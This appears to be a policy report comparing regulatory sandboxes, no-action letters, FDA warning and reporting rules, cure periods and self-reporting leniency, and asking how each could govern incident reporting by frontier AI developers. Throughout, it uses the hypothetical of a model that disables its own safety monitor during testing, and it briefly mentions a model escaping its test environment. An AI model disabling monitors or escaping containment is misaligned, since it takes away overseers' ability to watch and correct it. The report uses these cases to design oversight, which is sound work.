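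The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let companies apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have federal regulations waived or modified. A waiver could last ten years, which is too long to count as a test. If a product stays on the market under special terms for that long, those terms have in effect become the company's normal rules.

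### Who applies

Firms enter these programmes voluntarily, so a firm with something to hide can stay away. Upstart applied after its own analysis had found no unlawful disparate impact.

Suppose a no-action letter is worth $5 million to a developer in easier fundraising and legal certainty, and the reports cost $1 million to prepare. A developer that is confident in its model gains $4 million by applying. Another developer suspects a fault that would cost $10 million to fix and reveal. The regulator has a 20% chance of finding the fault if the developer doesn't apply and an 80% chance if it does. Applying therefore adds $6 million to the second developer's expected costs, for a net loss of $2 million, so the regulator receives reports only from the first developer.

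Supporters of these programmes can reply that a regulator learns methods as well as facts. The tests the monitor developed for Upstart's model could help an examiner assess a lender that would never have volunteered. The evidence on funding also supports this reply, because a valuable enough benefit brings in doubtful firms. In the example, the second developer would apply if the letter were worth more than $7 million. But a regulator that makes the benefit too large may waive rules it should have kept.

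### Plans and surprises

A more serious weakness for AI safety is that no-action letters cover only what a firm plans to do. An engineer who finds in the logs that a model disabled its monitor can't use one, because the event has already happened. Asking before the test wouldn't have helped, because the SEC's staff would have called the question hypothetical.

A no-action letter might even discourage the developer from reporting. Suppose a regulator had approved a testing plan in which a monitor runs at all times, but the monitor was disabled. The developer could lose the letter's protection by reporting this, because the facts would no longer match the plan. That gives it another reason to stay silent, so the penalty for silence would have to be higher.

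The CFPB's 2025 policy handled this sensibly. A recipient had to tell the bureau about important signs that the product was not performing as expected, including risks not identified in the application. The bureau could then end the letter, but it promised not to penalize past conduct that the letter covered. The main exception was for a firm that had not complied in good faith and had harmed consumers as a result. A firm that reported a problem promptly could therefore lose only its future protection. The policy did not last long enough to show whether firms would have trusted that promise.

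No-action letters can still help with surprises in one way, by settling beforehand which events count as critical safety incidents. A developer could describe its actual test procedure and ask whether a disabled monitor in a routine internal test would be one. The answer would spare its lawyers days of argument when such an event happened. If the regulator had said yes and the developer still didn't report the event, it would be harder for the developer to claim it lacked fair notice.

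### Favoritism and capture

An agency that spends years working with a firm may come to see the firm's success as its own. The CFPB's statistics on Upstart's approvals and interest rates were evidence about the lender, but they also advertised the bureau's new programme. Once an agency has publicly praised a product, its officials have a reason not to look hard for faults in it.

Inviting competitors and publishing applications, as the 2025 policy required, would reduce this danger. But a company might not apply if rivals will read its plans, and a safety regulator should not publish details that would help someone attack a model. Refusing to deal with firms individually avoids favoritism but leaves the agency knowing less. Relman Colfax's public reports suggest a middle course, in which an outsider examines the model in confidence and publishes the findings. That worked because Upstart opened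 its data to the monitor, but it did so under pressure from advocacy groups and senators, not as a condition of its no-action letter.

### What would have to change for a frontier developer

A financial sandbox limits harm by limiting the number of customers. If a lending model treats 1,000 applicants unfairly, the regulator can stop the test and order compensation. A frontier developer cannot be sure of limiting harm this way, because a model that escapes its test environment, or whose weights are stolen, can harm people who never took part, and stopping the test does not recover the model. A sandbox for frontier models should therefore suspend penalties while still requiring safeguards. For example, a developer that reports a failed monitor might avoid a fine, but it should still have to monitor the model.

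Developers would have to report much more often than quarterly, and the regulator would need access to test logs so that it did not depend on the developer's summary. It would also need the power to stop a test immediately, as national authorities have in the EU.

Regulators should approve a testing procedure rather than a particular version of a model, because versions soon go out of date. Upstart produced nine major versions of its model in about six years, and it left the programme when review threatened to delay another. The outside monitor, Relman Colfax, explains that Upstart updated the model before the monitor had finished analyzing the previous version, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same method to later versions.

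The small number of frontier developers creates other problems. Economists could compare many British firms that entered the sandbox at different times, but a comparison of five laboratories would not be convincing. Others in the industry would recognize a developer even if the regulator withheld its name from publications. The regulator may also come to depend on these few firms for its understanding of the technology, and a developer that threatens to leave would have considerable bargaining power.

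Finally, the promise has to come from someone with the power to keep it. The CFPB's letters never bound the states. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, but only the attorney general can seek a penalty. A letter from the Office would give a developer little reassurance unless the attorney general had agreed to it, and the developer would need similar promises in New York and Illinois.

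## How do drug and device regulators combine warnings with duties to report?

A no-action letter concerns what a firm plans to do, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, more often deals with violations that have already happened. It usually begins with a warning. However, drug and device makers must report injuries and deaths by fixed deadlines and have no right to extra time. The FDA also enforces the duty to post results on a public register of clinical trials, using a method very close to notice-and-cure. Nearly all the sponsors it warns post their missing results, but it warns few of the sponsors whose results are overdue.

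### From an inspection to a court

An FDA inspector who finds problems at a factory lists them on a Form 483 and gives it to the managers before leaving. The form records what the inspector saw and is not a finding that the firm broke the law. The firm doesn't have to reply, but under a 2009 policy, if a reply arrives within 15 business days, the FDA normally considers it before deciding whether to send a warning letter. A firm that replies quickly and has already started repairs may face no further action.

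If the reply doesn't satisfy the FDA, the agency may send a letter. Untitled letters cover violations that don't meet the threshold for a warning letter. The FDA sent them to Sanofi and Viatris for misleading claims in emails and a television advertisement, according to *FDA issues untitled letters to Sanofi and Viatris for false advertising*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Warning letters cover significant violations that may lead to enforcement if the firm doesn't correct them promptly, and the FDA normally asks for a written reply within 15 working days. RAPS's *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations, informed consent failure* describes warning letters to several drug makers over their manufacturing, and to a company that hadn't told clinical trial participants enough about the trial.

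A warning letter stays open until the FDA has verified the company's corrections, usually by inspecting again. The agency can then send a close-out letter, but it won't send one based only on a promise to make corrections. This is stricter than the Texas AI law, under which the company certifies its own cure.

If the firm still doesn't comply, the government can ask a court to seize the product or issue an injunction, which may stop production at a factory. It can also prosecute the firm and its managers. A first offense can be a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in prison, and prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone meant to break the law.

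### Why a warning is not a right

The FDA doesn't have to take these steps in order. Its Regulatory Procedures Manual, a handbook for staff, states that the agency has no legal obligation to warn a firm before taking enforcement action, except in a few specific areas. It can ask a court to seize a contaminated drug without writing to the maker first. Under federal law, the agency may choose not to refer a minor violation for prosecution if a written warning would serve the public interest. Some state privacy laws, by contrast, give firms a right to cure.

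Firms may still come to expect a warning, and they are probably right to expect one for a small fault such as a dirty storeroom, but a firm that conceals deaths can't be so confident. Because the FDA decides case by case, it can be lenient about small faults without promising leniency for the worst ones, but a firm then has to guess whether its own fault counts as small.

The FDA posts its warning letters online, where customers, investors and injured patients' lawyers can read them, so a warning harms the firm even if it then fixes every problem. Competitors can also learn what the agency objects to before their own inspections. A firm that satisfies the FDA soon after the Form 483 avoids most of this publicity, which gives it a reason to fix problems in the first few weeks.

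It is uncertain how much the letters change later conduct. Jung, Swann and colleagues (2021) noted in *An FDA Analysis of Inspected Entities After Receiving Official Action Indicated Letters* that there was little research even on whether recipients of letters about significant violations in clinical trials kept running trials.

### Deadlines without a cure period

A drug company has 15 calendar days to report a side effect that is both serious and unexpected, meaning that the drug's labeling doesn't list it. The period starts when the company first receives the information. A device maker has 30 calendar days to report that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The deadline is five working days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports.

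A firm breaks the law as soon as it misses a reporting deadline. An inspector who finds a late report might only list it on a Form 483, but the firm has no right to such lenient treatment.

The device rules also cover some points that the state AI laws leave open. A maker has to report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The 30-day reporting period starts when any employee becomes aware of the event, even if the company's lawyers haven't seen it. Filing a report is not an admission that the device was at fault.

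Under similar rules for AI, the engineer who found that a model had disabled its monitor might have started the reporting period just by reading the logs. The developer would also have less to fear from reporting before it understood the cause. It would still have to judge whether a repeat was likely to hurt anyone, and that judgment is much harder to make about a language model than about a heart pump.

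### How often reports come late

*Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2015) examined about 1.6 million reports subject to the 15-day deadline from January 2004 to June 2014. About 160,000, or 10%, were late, and about 40,000 of those involved a death. Companies were more likely to be late when reporting a death. They may have taken longer to verify deaths, but the rule doesn't allow extra time for that.

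For devices, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues published *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* in the *BMJ* in 2025. Their sample was 4.4 million manufacturer reports from September 2019 to December 2022:

| When the report arrived | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 9.1% |
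| Missing or invalid dates | 15.5% |

Of the reports with usable dates, 16% were late. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests that serious problems with reporting systems were limited to a few companies.

Two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months. This fits the earlier calculation that a company has little reason to hurry once it has missed a deadline, if the penalty doesn't grow and reporting late earns no credit. A more ordinary explanation is that a company may discover a backlog, perhaps because an inspector asked about it, and file thousands of old reports at once.

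Neither study could count events that companies never reported, so actual compliance is worse than these percentages. The studies also don't show what immediate enforcement would achieve, because the FDA often responds to late reports with a warning. They do show that a clear deadline with no cure period can bring in millions of reports, most of them on time, even when companies don't expect a fine for every lapse.

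### A cure period for missing trial results

ClinicalTrials.gov is a public register of medical studies. Under a 2007 law, the sponsor of a covered trial must post a summary of its results there, whether or not they favor the sponsor, generally within a year of when researchers finish collecting the main data. In *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) estimated that this duty applied to fewer than 15% of the registered studies begun between January 2017 and January 2023.

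The FDA's procedure for missing clinical trial results is the closest existing test of notice-and-cure for disclosure, because sponsors may have reasons to hide the results and get time to post them before facing a fine. Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) describes two stages. The FDA first sends a "pre-notice" and checks the register again after 30 days. If the results are still missing, it publishes a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor another 30 days. The FDA decides whether to seek a penalty only after that second period.

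The statute provides for the formal notice, but FDA added the pre-notice itself. The 30 days after a pre-notice are also not a firm limit. The advocacy group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines asked FDA to treat sponsors that ignore pre-notices more strictly. FDA (2024) refused, replying that a sponsor working promptly and diligently on the problem should get enough time to finish.

The fine can be up to $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each day the violation continues after the 30-day period. Inflation adjustments have raised the daily amount to $14,724 per study, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. A sponsor that ignored a formal notice for a year beyond the 30 days could owe about $5.4 million, more than five times California's maximum fine for a frontier developer that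 hides an incident.

The FDA had not collected any of this money by mid-2026.

| Step | How many | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-notice | 232 from 2013 to April 2026 | Over 90% of those sent by December 2023 led to a correction |
| Formal notice of noncompliance | 8 since 2021 | The FDA had sent response letters in 6 cases |
| Fine | None | |

*Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026), a post on an FDA law blog, gives the count of letters. The success rate comes from *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight*, which Califf wrote as FDA commissioner, when the agency had sent just over 100 pre-notices. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists the formal notices, and its penalties column is empty.

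Independent researchers had already found a similar success rate. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, used a freedom-of-information request to obtain every pre-notice the FDA had sent up to April 2021. Of the 57 pre-notices about missing results, more than 90% had led to a report by that August. The median sponsor took about three weeks. The first three sponsors to receive formal notices all posted their results within a month.

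This is impressive for a letter that costs the sponsor nothing. Some of these sponsors might have reported soon anyway, and there was no comparison group. But a sponsor months overdue that reports three weeks after a letter was probably prompted by it.

### The sponsors that get no letter

The overall record is much weaker. Among 13,327 trials that ended between January 2008 and August 2012, sponsors reported results for 13.4% within a year and 38.3% by September 2013, according to *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*. Reporting improved after more detailed rules took effect in January 2017. Of 4,209 covered trials with results due by September 2019, sponsors reported results on time for 40.9%, and on time or late for 63.8%.

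Timeliness has shown little sign of improvement since then. Of the trials with results due in 2022, 37.5% reported them on time. Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month* cites a tracking website that counted 77.7% of 19,429 trials as compliant in October 2023, but a figure that high almost certainly includes late reports. In March 2026, FDA said that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to fall under the duty had no results reported. These counts define a covered trial differently, so they don't prove that compliance got worse between 2023 and 2026.

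The gap between the 41% of trials with results on time and the 90% of drug side-effect reports on time does not show that a cure period halves compliance. The drug study counted only reports that arrived, while the trial figure counts every trial that was required to report. Among the trials that had reported by 2019, 64% had done so on time. That is still well below 90%, but the cure period may not explain the difference, because summarizing a whole trial takes more work than reporting on one patient, and the two duties differ in other ways too.

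The letters reached very few of the sponsors in default. Ramachandran and colleagues compared the 57 pre-notices with almost 3,000 trials that had no results in early 2021. The FDA had sent none to federal agencies, although the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was responsible for many overdue trials. The FDA has since increased its pace to about 55 pre-notices a year. At that rate, it would need more than 50 years to send one for each of the roughly 3,000 trials that it identified in 2026 as possibly in default.

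A sponsor that understands the procedure can therefore wait for the FDA's first letter before reporting. The daily fine can't begin until 30 days after a formal notice, and the FDA has nearly always sent a pre-notice long before that. Until the first letter arrives, the expected penalty for not reporting is close to zero, and raising the daily fine to $100,000 would hardly change it.

The FDA sent its first formal notice to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021. The case drew attention because it was the first, so it offers a rough test of whether a notice to one sponsor prompts others to report on time. Among 13,914 trials due to report by September 2022, the share reported on time was 40.7% before April 2021 and 42.3% after it. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, and the 2022 figure of 37.5% suggests that it didn't last. The pandemic disrupted reporting in the same years, so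 one can't attribute either change to the notice with much confidence.

Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight*, examined 32 cases for Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, the group that had petitioned the FDA. They found that the sooner the FDA sent a pre-notice, the sooner the sponsor complied, and that formal notices brought faster responses than pre-notices. They recommend sending more of both. The first result would be expected if sponsors wait for a letter before reporting, since a letter sent a year earlier would then bring the report about a year earlier. That supports sending letters earlier, but it is also evidence that the threat of a letter does little by itself to make sponsors report.

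### Concealment or muddle

Whether fines would help depends partly on why sponsors don't report. Marty Makary, as FDA commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results and mentioned their share prices. Wicks and Clissold think deliberate concealment is uncommon. In their experience, the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who was responsible for reporting. Sometimes the original sponsor no longer exists.

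The pattern across sponsors favors the second view. *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, which Tidmarsh wrote as head of the agency's drug center, cites a study in which large companies generally reported better than academic medical centers. We would expect the opposite if fear for the share price were the main cause. Large companies have departments for regulatory paperwork, while a professor running one trial may have no help with it. Califf and colleagues also cite interviews with trial staff, which found that the main difficulty was confusion about the requirements and how to submit the data.

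A letter works very well on a sponsor that forgot to report, which may explain much of the 90% success rate, but it would presumably work less well on one that had decided to hide a bad result. About 70% of covered trials eventually have results reported, which is evidence against the simplest economic model, in which a company with no fine to fear never reports. Professional ethics, staff whose job is to file reports, and funders' power to withhold grants must account for a good part of that reporting.

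### Why the FDA has not fined anyone

In its 2024 reply, the FDA said that to impose a fine it has to gather evidence and witnesses and prove the violation before an administrative judge. The sponsor can then appeal to a departmental board and after that to a federal court. Even a pre-notice takes some work, because staff have to read confidential documents for each trial to tell whether the law covers it, which no software can do reliably. The agency declined to promise 250 pre-notices a year because it would rather spend the time where it expects the greatest effect on public health.

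This is a reasonable argument for sending a letter before suing, but a less convincing one for never suing. A single case could be worth bringing if it persuaded hundreds of other sponsors to report without a letter, but nobody can say whether it would, because the FDA has never brought one. A sponsor that missed the one-year deadline could hardly claim, as the drug company did in *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham*, that years of official inaction had led it to think its conduct was lawful, because the deadline is hard to misread.

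The FDA did agree to publish pre-notices, as the petitioners had asked. It posted all the earlier ones in December 2023 and committed to adding new ones every quarter, so even the first letter is now somewhat embarrassing to receive.

The FDA has since found an easier way to reach more sponsors. On March 30, 2026, it sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It described this as an extra step before it considers further action, so a sponsor may now get a reminder, a pre-notice and a formal notice before any fine. The reminders will show whether warnings work when nearly everyone in default gets one. If most recipients post their results, earlier enforcement was weak more because the FDA sent few letters than because it imposed no fines.

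The agency has also kept writing to individual sponsors. Duchesnay and Addex Pharma received letters in October over missing results, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

### How an AI regulator's position differs

Anyone can see that a registered trial has no results, because the register shows when the trial finished. The FDA's own figures show that fewer than 5% of its pre-notices came from inspections or complaints, and nearly all the rest came from searching databases. An attorney general can similarly warn a company that has failed to publish its frontier AI framework, and the FDA's experience suggests the company would probably publish it within weeks. But no public record shows that a developer has failed to report an incident, so a regulator can't send a pre-notice about a disabled monitor that only the developer knows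 of.

Medical regulators also receive reports from people outside the company. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* explains that hospitals must report certain device injuries and deaths, and that doctors and patients may do so voluntarily. If a device maker hides an injury, the surgeon who saw it can still report it. Customers can report harm from an AI model, but when a problem appears in an internal test, the only likely report other than the developer's own is from an employee who decides to speak.

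Inspectors make concealment even riskier because they can visit a factory, read its complaint files and compare them with the reports the firm sent. California's frontier AI law sets up no comparable inspection program. FDA warnings also have more force because the agency licenses most drugs and many devices before sale and may hold up a new product until the firm fixes the faults at its factory. A frontier developer needs no license to release its next model, so an official who sends it a warning has less leverage.

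An AI regulator would have an easier task in one respect, because there are so few large frontier developers. The FDA has to watch thousands of sponsors, many of them small or short-lived, and can write to only a few. A state office could check every large frontier developer each quarter and follow up on each missing document. It would not have to rely on a warning to one developer to deter the others, at least for violations it can see.

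## Do cure periods and leniency for self-reporting work in practice?

Firms that receive a cure notice usually fix the fault, at least when it is publicly visible on a website. There is much less evidence that a right to cure makes other firms comply before they receive a notice. Rewards for reporting first have their strongest record against price-fixing cartels, where each member fears that another will confess. In environmental law, thousands of facilities have claimed such a reward, but mostly for minor violations.

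### California's 30-day right

Privacy laws had cure periods before AI laws did. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets people find out what personal information a business holds about them and tell it to stop selling that information. Under the text in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), a business violated the act only if it failed to cure an alleged violation within 30 days of being notified. It then owed up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional.

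The attorney general began sending notices on July 1, 2020. A year later, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that 75% of the businesses that had received one had fixed the alleged violations within 30 days. Mintz's *California AG Releases Important CCPA Enforcement Information* (2021), a law firm's client alert, reports that the other 25% were either still within their 30 days or under investigation. Because Bonta combined those two groups, the cure rate among businesses whose time had run out could have been anywhere from 75% to 100%. Bonta said only that the office had sent "quite a few" notices, Duball reports in *California attorney general offers CCPA enforcement update, launches reporting tool*.

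An official could find most of these faults by visiting a company's website. Of the 27 examples the attorney general published, Hunton's *California Attorney General Issues Summary of CCPA Enforcement Actions* counts 14 involving an inadequate privacy policy and nine involving a missing link or a faulty process for opting out of data sales. Some faults came to light through complaints. Users of one social media platform complained that it was slow to answer their requests, and the company changed how it responded.

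Some cures only changed what the business did afterward. JD Supra's *Worth the Wait* describes a data broker that had sold personal information without the required opt-out link and cured the violation by adding the link. Adding it did not recover the information the broker had already sold.

### Why California ended the right

Bonta's predecessor, Xavier Becerra, asked the legislature to remove the cure right in 2019, before enforcement had started. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 561 (Jackson)* (2019) presents the argument that a company might break the law as a "business decision", because the attorney general probably wouldn't notice and fixing the violation later would cost less than complying from the start. If compliance costs $100,000 whenever the company pays for it, and the chance of a notice is 5% a year, a company that waits expects to spend only $5,000 in the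 first year. Becerra added that this disadvantages honest competitors, who paid at the outset.

Advertising associations replied that a cure period gives businesses a strong incentive to adjust their practices quickly. According to the committee's analysis, the opposite was more likely. Both could be right, since a cure period may speed up the response to a notice while giving firms a reason to wait for one.

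The bill failed, but in November 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, which ended businesses' ability to avoid penalties by curing violations, according to the California Secretary of State's official voter guide. The change took effect on January 1, 2023. ITIF, a technology think tank, objected in *Proposition 24 Took Away the Only Good Thing in California's Privacy Legislation* (2020). Neither side had results to cite, because Bonta's 75% figure came out eight months after the vote. California's decision to end the right to cure therefore wasn't based on evidence that it had failed in practice.

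In the last months of the cure right, California Attorney General Rob Bonta used a cure notice as a step toward a penalty. Sephora, a cosmetics retailer, paid $1.2 million in August 2022 after Bonta alleged that it hadn't told customers it was selling their data, had ignored automatic opt-out signals from their browsers and hadn't cured either violation within 30 days. His office had also sent cure notices to more than 100 other businesses, according to Courthouse News.

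California's privacy agency can still give a business time to fix a violation, but businesses no longer have a right to that time. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Data Privacy FAQs*, the agency may consider whether the business intended to break the law and what it did voluntarily to fix the problem before the agency told it of the complaint. A business that acts before it hears from the agency therefore has a better chance of leniency than one that waits, which was not true when businesses had a right to time to fix violations.

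### Firms that received no notice

The 75% figure describes businesses that the attorney general picked because something looked wrong. Learning whether the cure right made firms careless requires looking at the other businesses, which a few researchers have done by visiting websites.

*(Un)clear and (In)conspicuous* (2020) examined the 500 most popular sites while the cure right was in force. By January 2021, 99.1% of those that sold personal information offered some way to opt out, which does not fit well with a simple prediction that firms will ignore the law until they get a letter. But only 85.6% had put an opt-out link on their homepage, as the law required, and less popular sites probably did worse, according to the study. Data brokers are a useful check because selling data is their business. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) cites a Consumer Reports study of 216 registered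 brokers, of which 24 (11.1%) lacked the required link.

Ending the cure right didn't bring everyone into compliance either. Tran, Feamster and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time*, tracked opt-out links after the 2023 change and found a significant number of covered websites that offered no way to opt out. These studies can't show whether ending the right raised or lowered compliance, because they covered different sites and Proposition 24 changed some of the duties along with the penalties.

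### Connecticut's notices

Connecticut's privacy law gave firms 60 days to cure violations through the end of 2024, but only if the attorney general decided a cure was possible. The legislature required a public report on the results. Six months after the law took effect, the Connecticut Attorney General's *Report to the General Assembly's General Law Committee* (2024) counted more than a dozen cure notices, ten of them about privacy policies. Several companies made changes quickly, and some improved parts of their policies that the notice hadn't mentioned. But every case needed further correspondence, and the office could not say how many companies had fully cured their violations.

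By April 2025 the office had sent more than two dozen notices about privacy policies, and nearly all the recipients had taken steps to comply. But according to its *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025), it was still finding glaring faults in other companies' policies, including some that nobody had updated for years. So the notices had not prompted every other company to check its own policy.

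One recipient, the ticket marketplace TicketNetwork, abused the process. The office wrote to the company in November 2023 about a privacy notice that was largely unreadable and had broken tools for exercising privacy rights. The company had until January 8, 2024 to fix them. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $85,000 Settlement with TicketNetwork* (2025), it repeatedly claimed to have fixed the problems when it hadn't, and it finished only in December 2024. The office could catch this by looking at the company's website. If an AI developer claimed to have repaired the monitor that its model had disabled, an official could not check the claim so easily.

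Cure notices also seem to suit some duties better than others. Connecticut added protections for minors in October 2024. The Connecticut Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026) explains that the office issued only two violation notices about them in the first year and relied mostly on requests for information, because many of the problems were complex and not easily "fixed". It is harder to settle in 60 days whether an app's design harms teenagers than whether a link works, and many duties in a frontier AI framework raise questions more like the first.

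Since the cure right ended in January 2025, companies can no longer insist on a chance to fix a violation before the office takes action, but enforcement has changed less than one might expect. The office still writes to companies about faulty privacy policies, though it now calls the letters notices of violation. The first settlement under the law, with TicketNetwork, came from a case that began while the cure right was still in force.

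### Late reports of data breaches

Connecticut's separate data breach law is a closer parallel to AI incident reporting, since a company may be the only one that knows of a breach. The company must notify the attorney general and affected residents within 60 days of discovering the breach, and it has no right to cure a late notice. The attorney general's office received more than 1,830 notifications in 2025, compared with just over 800 in 2019. It also sent 63 warning letters about delays.

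The office has gradually moved from warning companies about late reports to collecting payments from them. In a 2024 settlement, Nextiva, an internet phone company, paid $15,000 after taking more than three and a half years to notify people of a breach. In 2025 Omni Healthcare paid $105,000 after waiting more than 14 months to report a ransomware attack that exposed the data of 330 Connecticut residents. A company that reports late again after a warning letter may face a higher penalty, because the office may treat the second delay as willful.

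Companies often argue that they haven't "discovered" a breach until they know whose data it affected. Connecticut's attorney general disagrees and counts the 60 days from when the company becomes aware of suspicious activity. If California's attorney general read "discovering" in the frontier law the same way, the 15-day period could begin when the engineer noticed the disabled monitor in the logs, even if the lawyers were still debating it.

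The rise in notifications doesn't prove that companies became more honest. The number of breaches may have risen too, and nobody can count the breaches that companies hid.

### Texas kept its right

The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act, which took effect in July 2024, gives companies 30 days to cure a violation, and this right has no expiration date. As under the state's AI law, a company must confirm its fix in writing. Despite the permanent right to cure, the attorney general sued the insurer Allstate under the privacy law in January 2025 over driving data that its subsidiary had gathered through phone apps.

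Comparing websites in Texas with those in California may not show what difference the right to cure makes, because a company that operates in both states may follow the stricter law everywhere. Tran and colleagues found that a number of websites showed the opt-out link in every state they examined.

### What the EPA offers firms that report first

Several federal programs reward people or companies that come forward before the government finds them.

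| Program | What the reporter avoids | When to report | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA Audit Policy | The part of the fine based on how serious the violation was | Within 21 days of discovery | Repeat violations, serious harm, breach of an order |
| Justice Department's Criminal Division | Prosecution, though the company gives up its profits | Reasonably promptly, before an investigation is imminent | Aggravating circumstances, such as a recent similar offense |
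| Justice Department's cartel leniency | Prosecution | Promptly, and before any other member | Ringleaders and firms that coerced others |
| NASA's aviation reporting system | A fine or suspension | Within 10 days | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations |

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered its Audit Policy since 1995. *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025) lists nine conditions a company must meet to qualify. The company must have looked for the violation voluntarily and found it through an audit or compliance system. It must then have disclosed the violation within 21 days of discovery and corrected it within 60. It must also have come forward independently, before the agency would have found the violation anyway.

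The policy excludes violators that had the same or a closely related violation at the same facility within three years, according to NMFRC's *Looking for Trouble?*, a guide to the policy. It also excludes violations that caused serious actual harm, may have posed an imminent and substantial danger, or broke a court order or a settlement with the agency, according to the National Law Review. The remaining conditions are to prevent a recurrence and to cooperate.

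A fine under the environmental laws generally has two parts, one based on the gravity of the violation and one that takes back what the company gained by it. According to the text of the EPA's policy, a company that meets all nine conditions can avoid the entire gravity-based part but may still owe the other. If it saved $300,000 by running a factory without a required filter, it could have to pay that $300,000. This makes it less profitable to break the rule and confess later. The Texas AI law has no such feature, so a company that cures in time keeps whatever it gained before the notice.

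The EPA gives credit only for violations that a company finds voluntarily, which excludes any found through monitoring the law already requires. California requires large developers to carry out the tests in their own frameworks, so if a frontier AI law copied the EPA's rule, a fault found in one of those tests might not earn credit. That would give developers another reason to promise few tests.

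### Who used the Audit Policy, and what they disclosed

About 28,000 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1995 and 2020. The EPA refused credit because of serious harm or danger fewer than 12 times, according to agency figures quoted by the law firm Goldberg Segalla. The agency presents this as a sign of success, but it may mean only that companies with serious violations stayed away, since they had little to gain by applying.

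Pfaff and Sanchirico tested this in 2004 by comparing violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found through its usual enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor and was more likely to involve paperwork, such as a missing report, than the release of pollution.

There are at least three possible explanations. Companies may have hidden their serious violations, or the exclusions may have made those violations ineligible. Audits may also be better at finding missing paperwork than leaks. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, but in each case an agency that counts disclosures will overestimate how much it has learned.

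Minor disclosures might still be useful if they identify companies that behave well in other ways. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators had shifted inspections and other enforcement resources away from these companies, and the study concluded that the reduced scrutiny was deserved. This is the best evidence that leniency for self-reporting does more than excuse paperwork violations.

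But the effect was uneven. In the 2008 version of their study, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of fewer accidental toxic releases at facilities with clean compliance records, but no such evidence at facilities with worse records. An agency that relaxed inspections for every company that self-reported would therefore sometimes relax them for companies that still needed them. Companies also chose whether to disclose, so part of the improvement may have come from managers who had already decided to take compliance more seriously.

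In a separate article, the same two researchers had studied which facilities disclose their own violations. Facilities were more likely to do so if regulators had recently inspected them, taken action against them or singled them out for closer attention. The researchers found some evidence that state laws granting immunity encouraged disclosure, but none that laws keeping audit documents confidential did. Rewarding disclosure seems to work best on companies that already expect an inspection, so an agency can't use it as a substitute for inspections.

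### Fraud and bribery

The SEC set out its approach to corporate self-reporting in 2001, when it explained why it had taken no action against the Seaboard Corporation. A subsidiary's controller had falsified its accounts. Seaboard dismissed the controller, told the public and the SEC, and gave investigators everything they asked for. The SEC said that in future cases it would consider how well a company had policed itself beforehand, whether it reported the misconduct, how it repaired the damage and how fully it cooperated, but it would not promise any particular result.

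The SEC has treated some companies leniently under these factors. In 2024 it charged Cloopen, a Chinese cloud communications company, with accounting fraud but imposed no fine, because Cloopen had reported the fraud, helped investigators and made reforms. A lawyer can show a client such cases but can't tell the client how the SEC will treat it.

The Justice Department has tried to make its offer more definite. Its Criminal Division used to apply only a presumption that it would not prosecute a company that came forward. Under its May 2025 policy, the division will decline to prosecute a company that discloses misconduct voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims. A company that reports in good faith but narrowly misses the conditions can get a 75% reduction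 in its fine, compared with at most 50% for one that cooperates without having reported.

In August 2025 the department declined to prosecute the insurer Liberty Mutual, whose Indian subsidiary had bribed officials at state-owned banks. Liberty Mutual had disclosed the bribes and agreed to give up about $4.7 million in profits. Such outcomes show that the government keeps its promise of leniency, but they are weak evidence that the policy has increased reporting, because they don't show how many companies found bribes and kept quiet.

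### Cartels

The members of a price-fixing cartel all know about the crime, so any of them can expose the others. Since 1993 the Justice Department has guaranteed that it will not prosecute the first member, but not the second, to confess before an investigation begins, if that member meets the other conditions. Applications for leniency rose from roughly one a year under the older, more discretionary policy to about one a month after the change.

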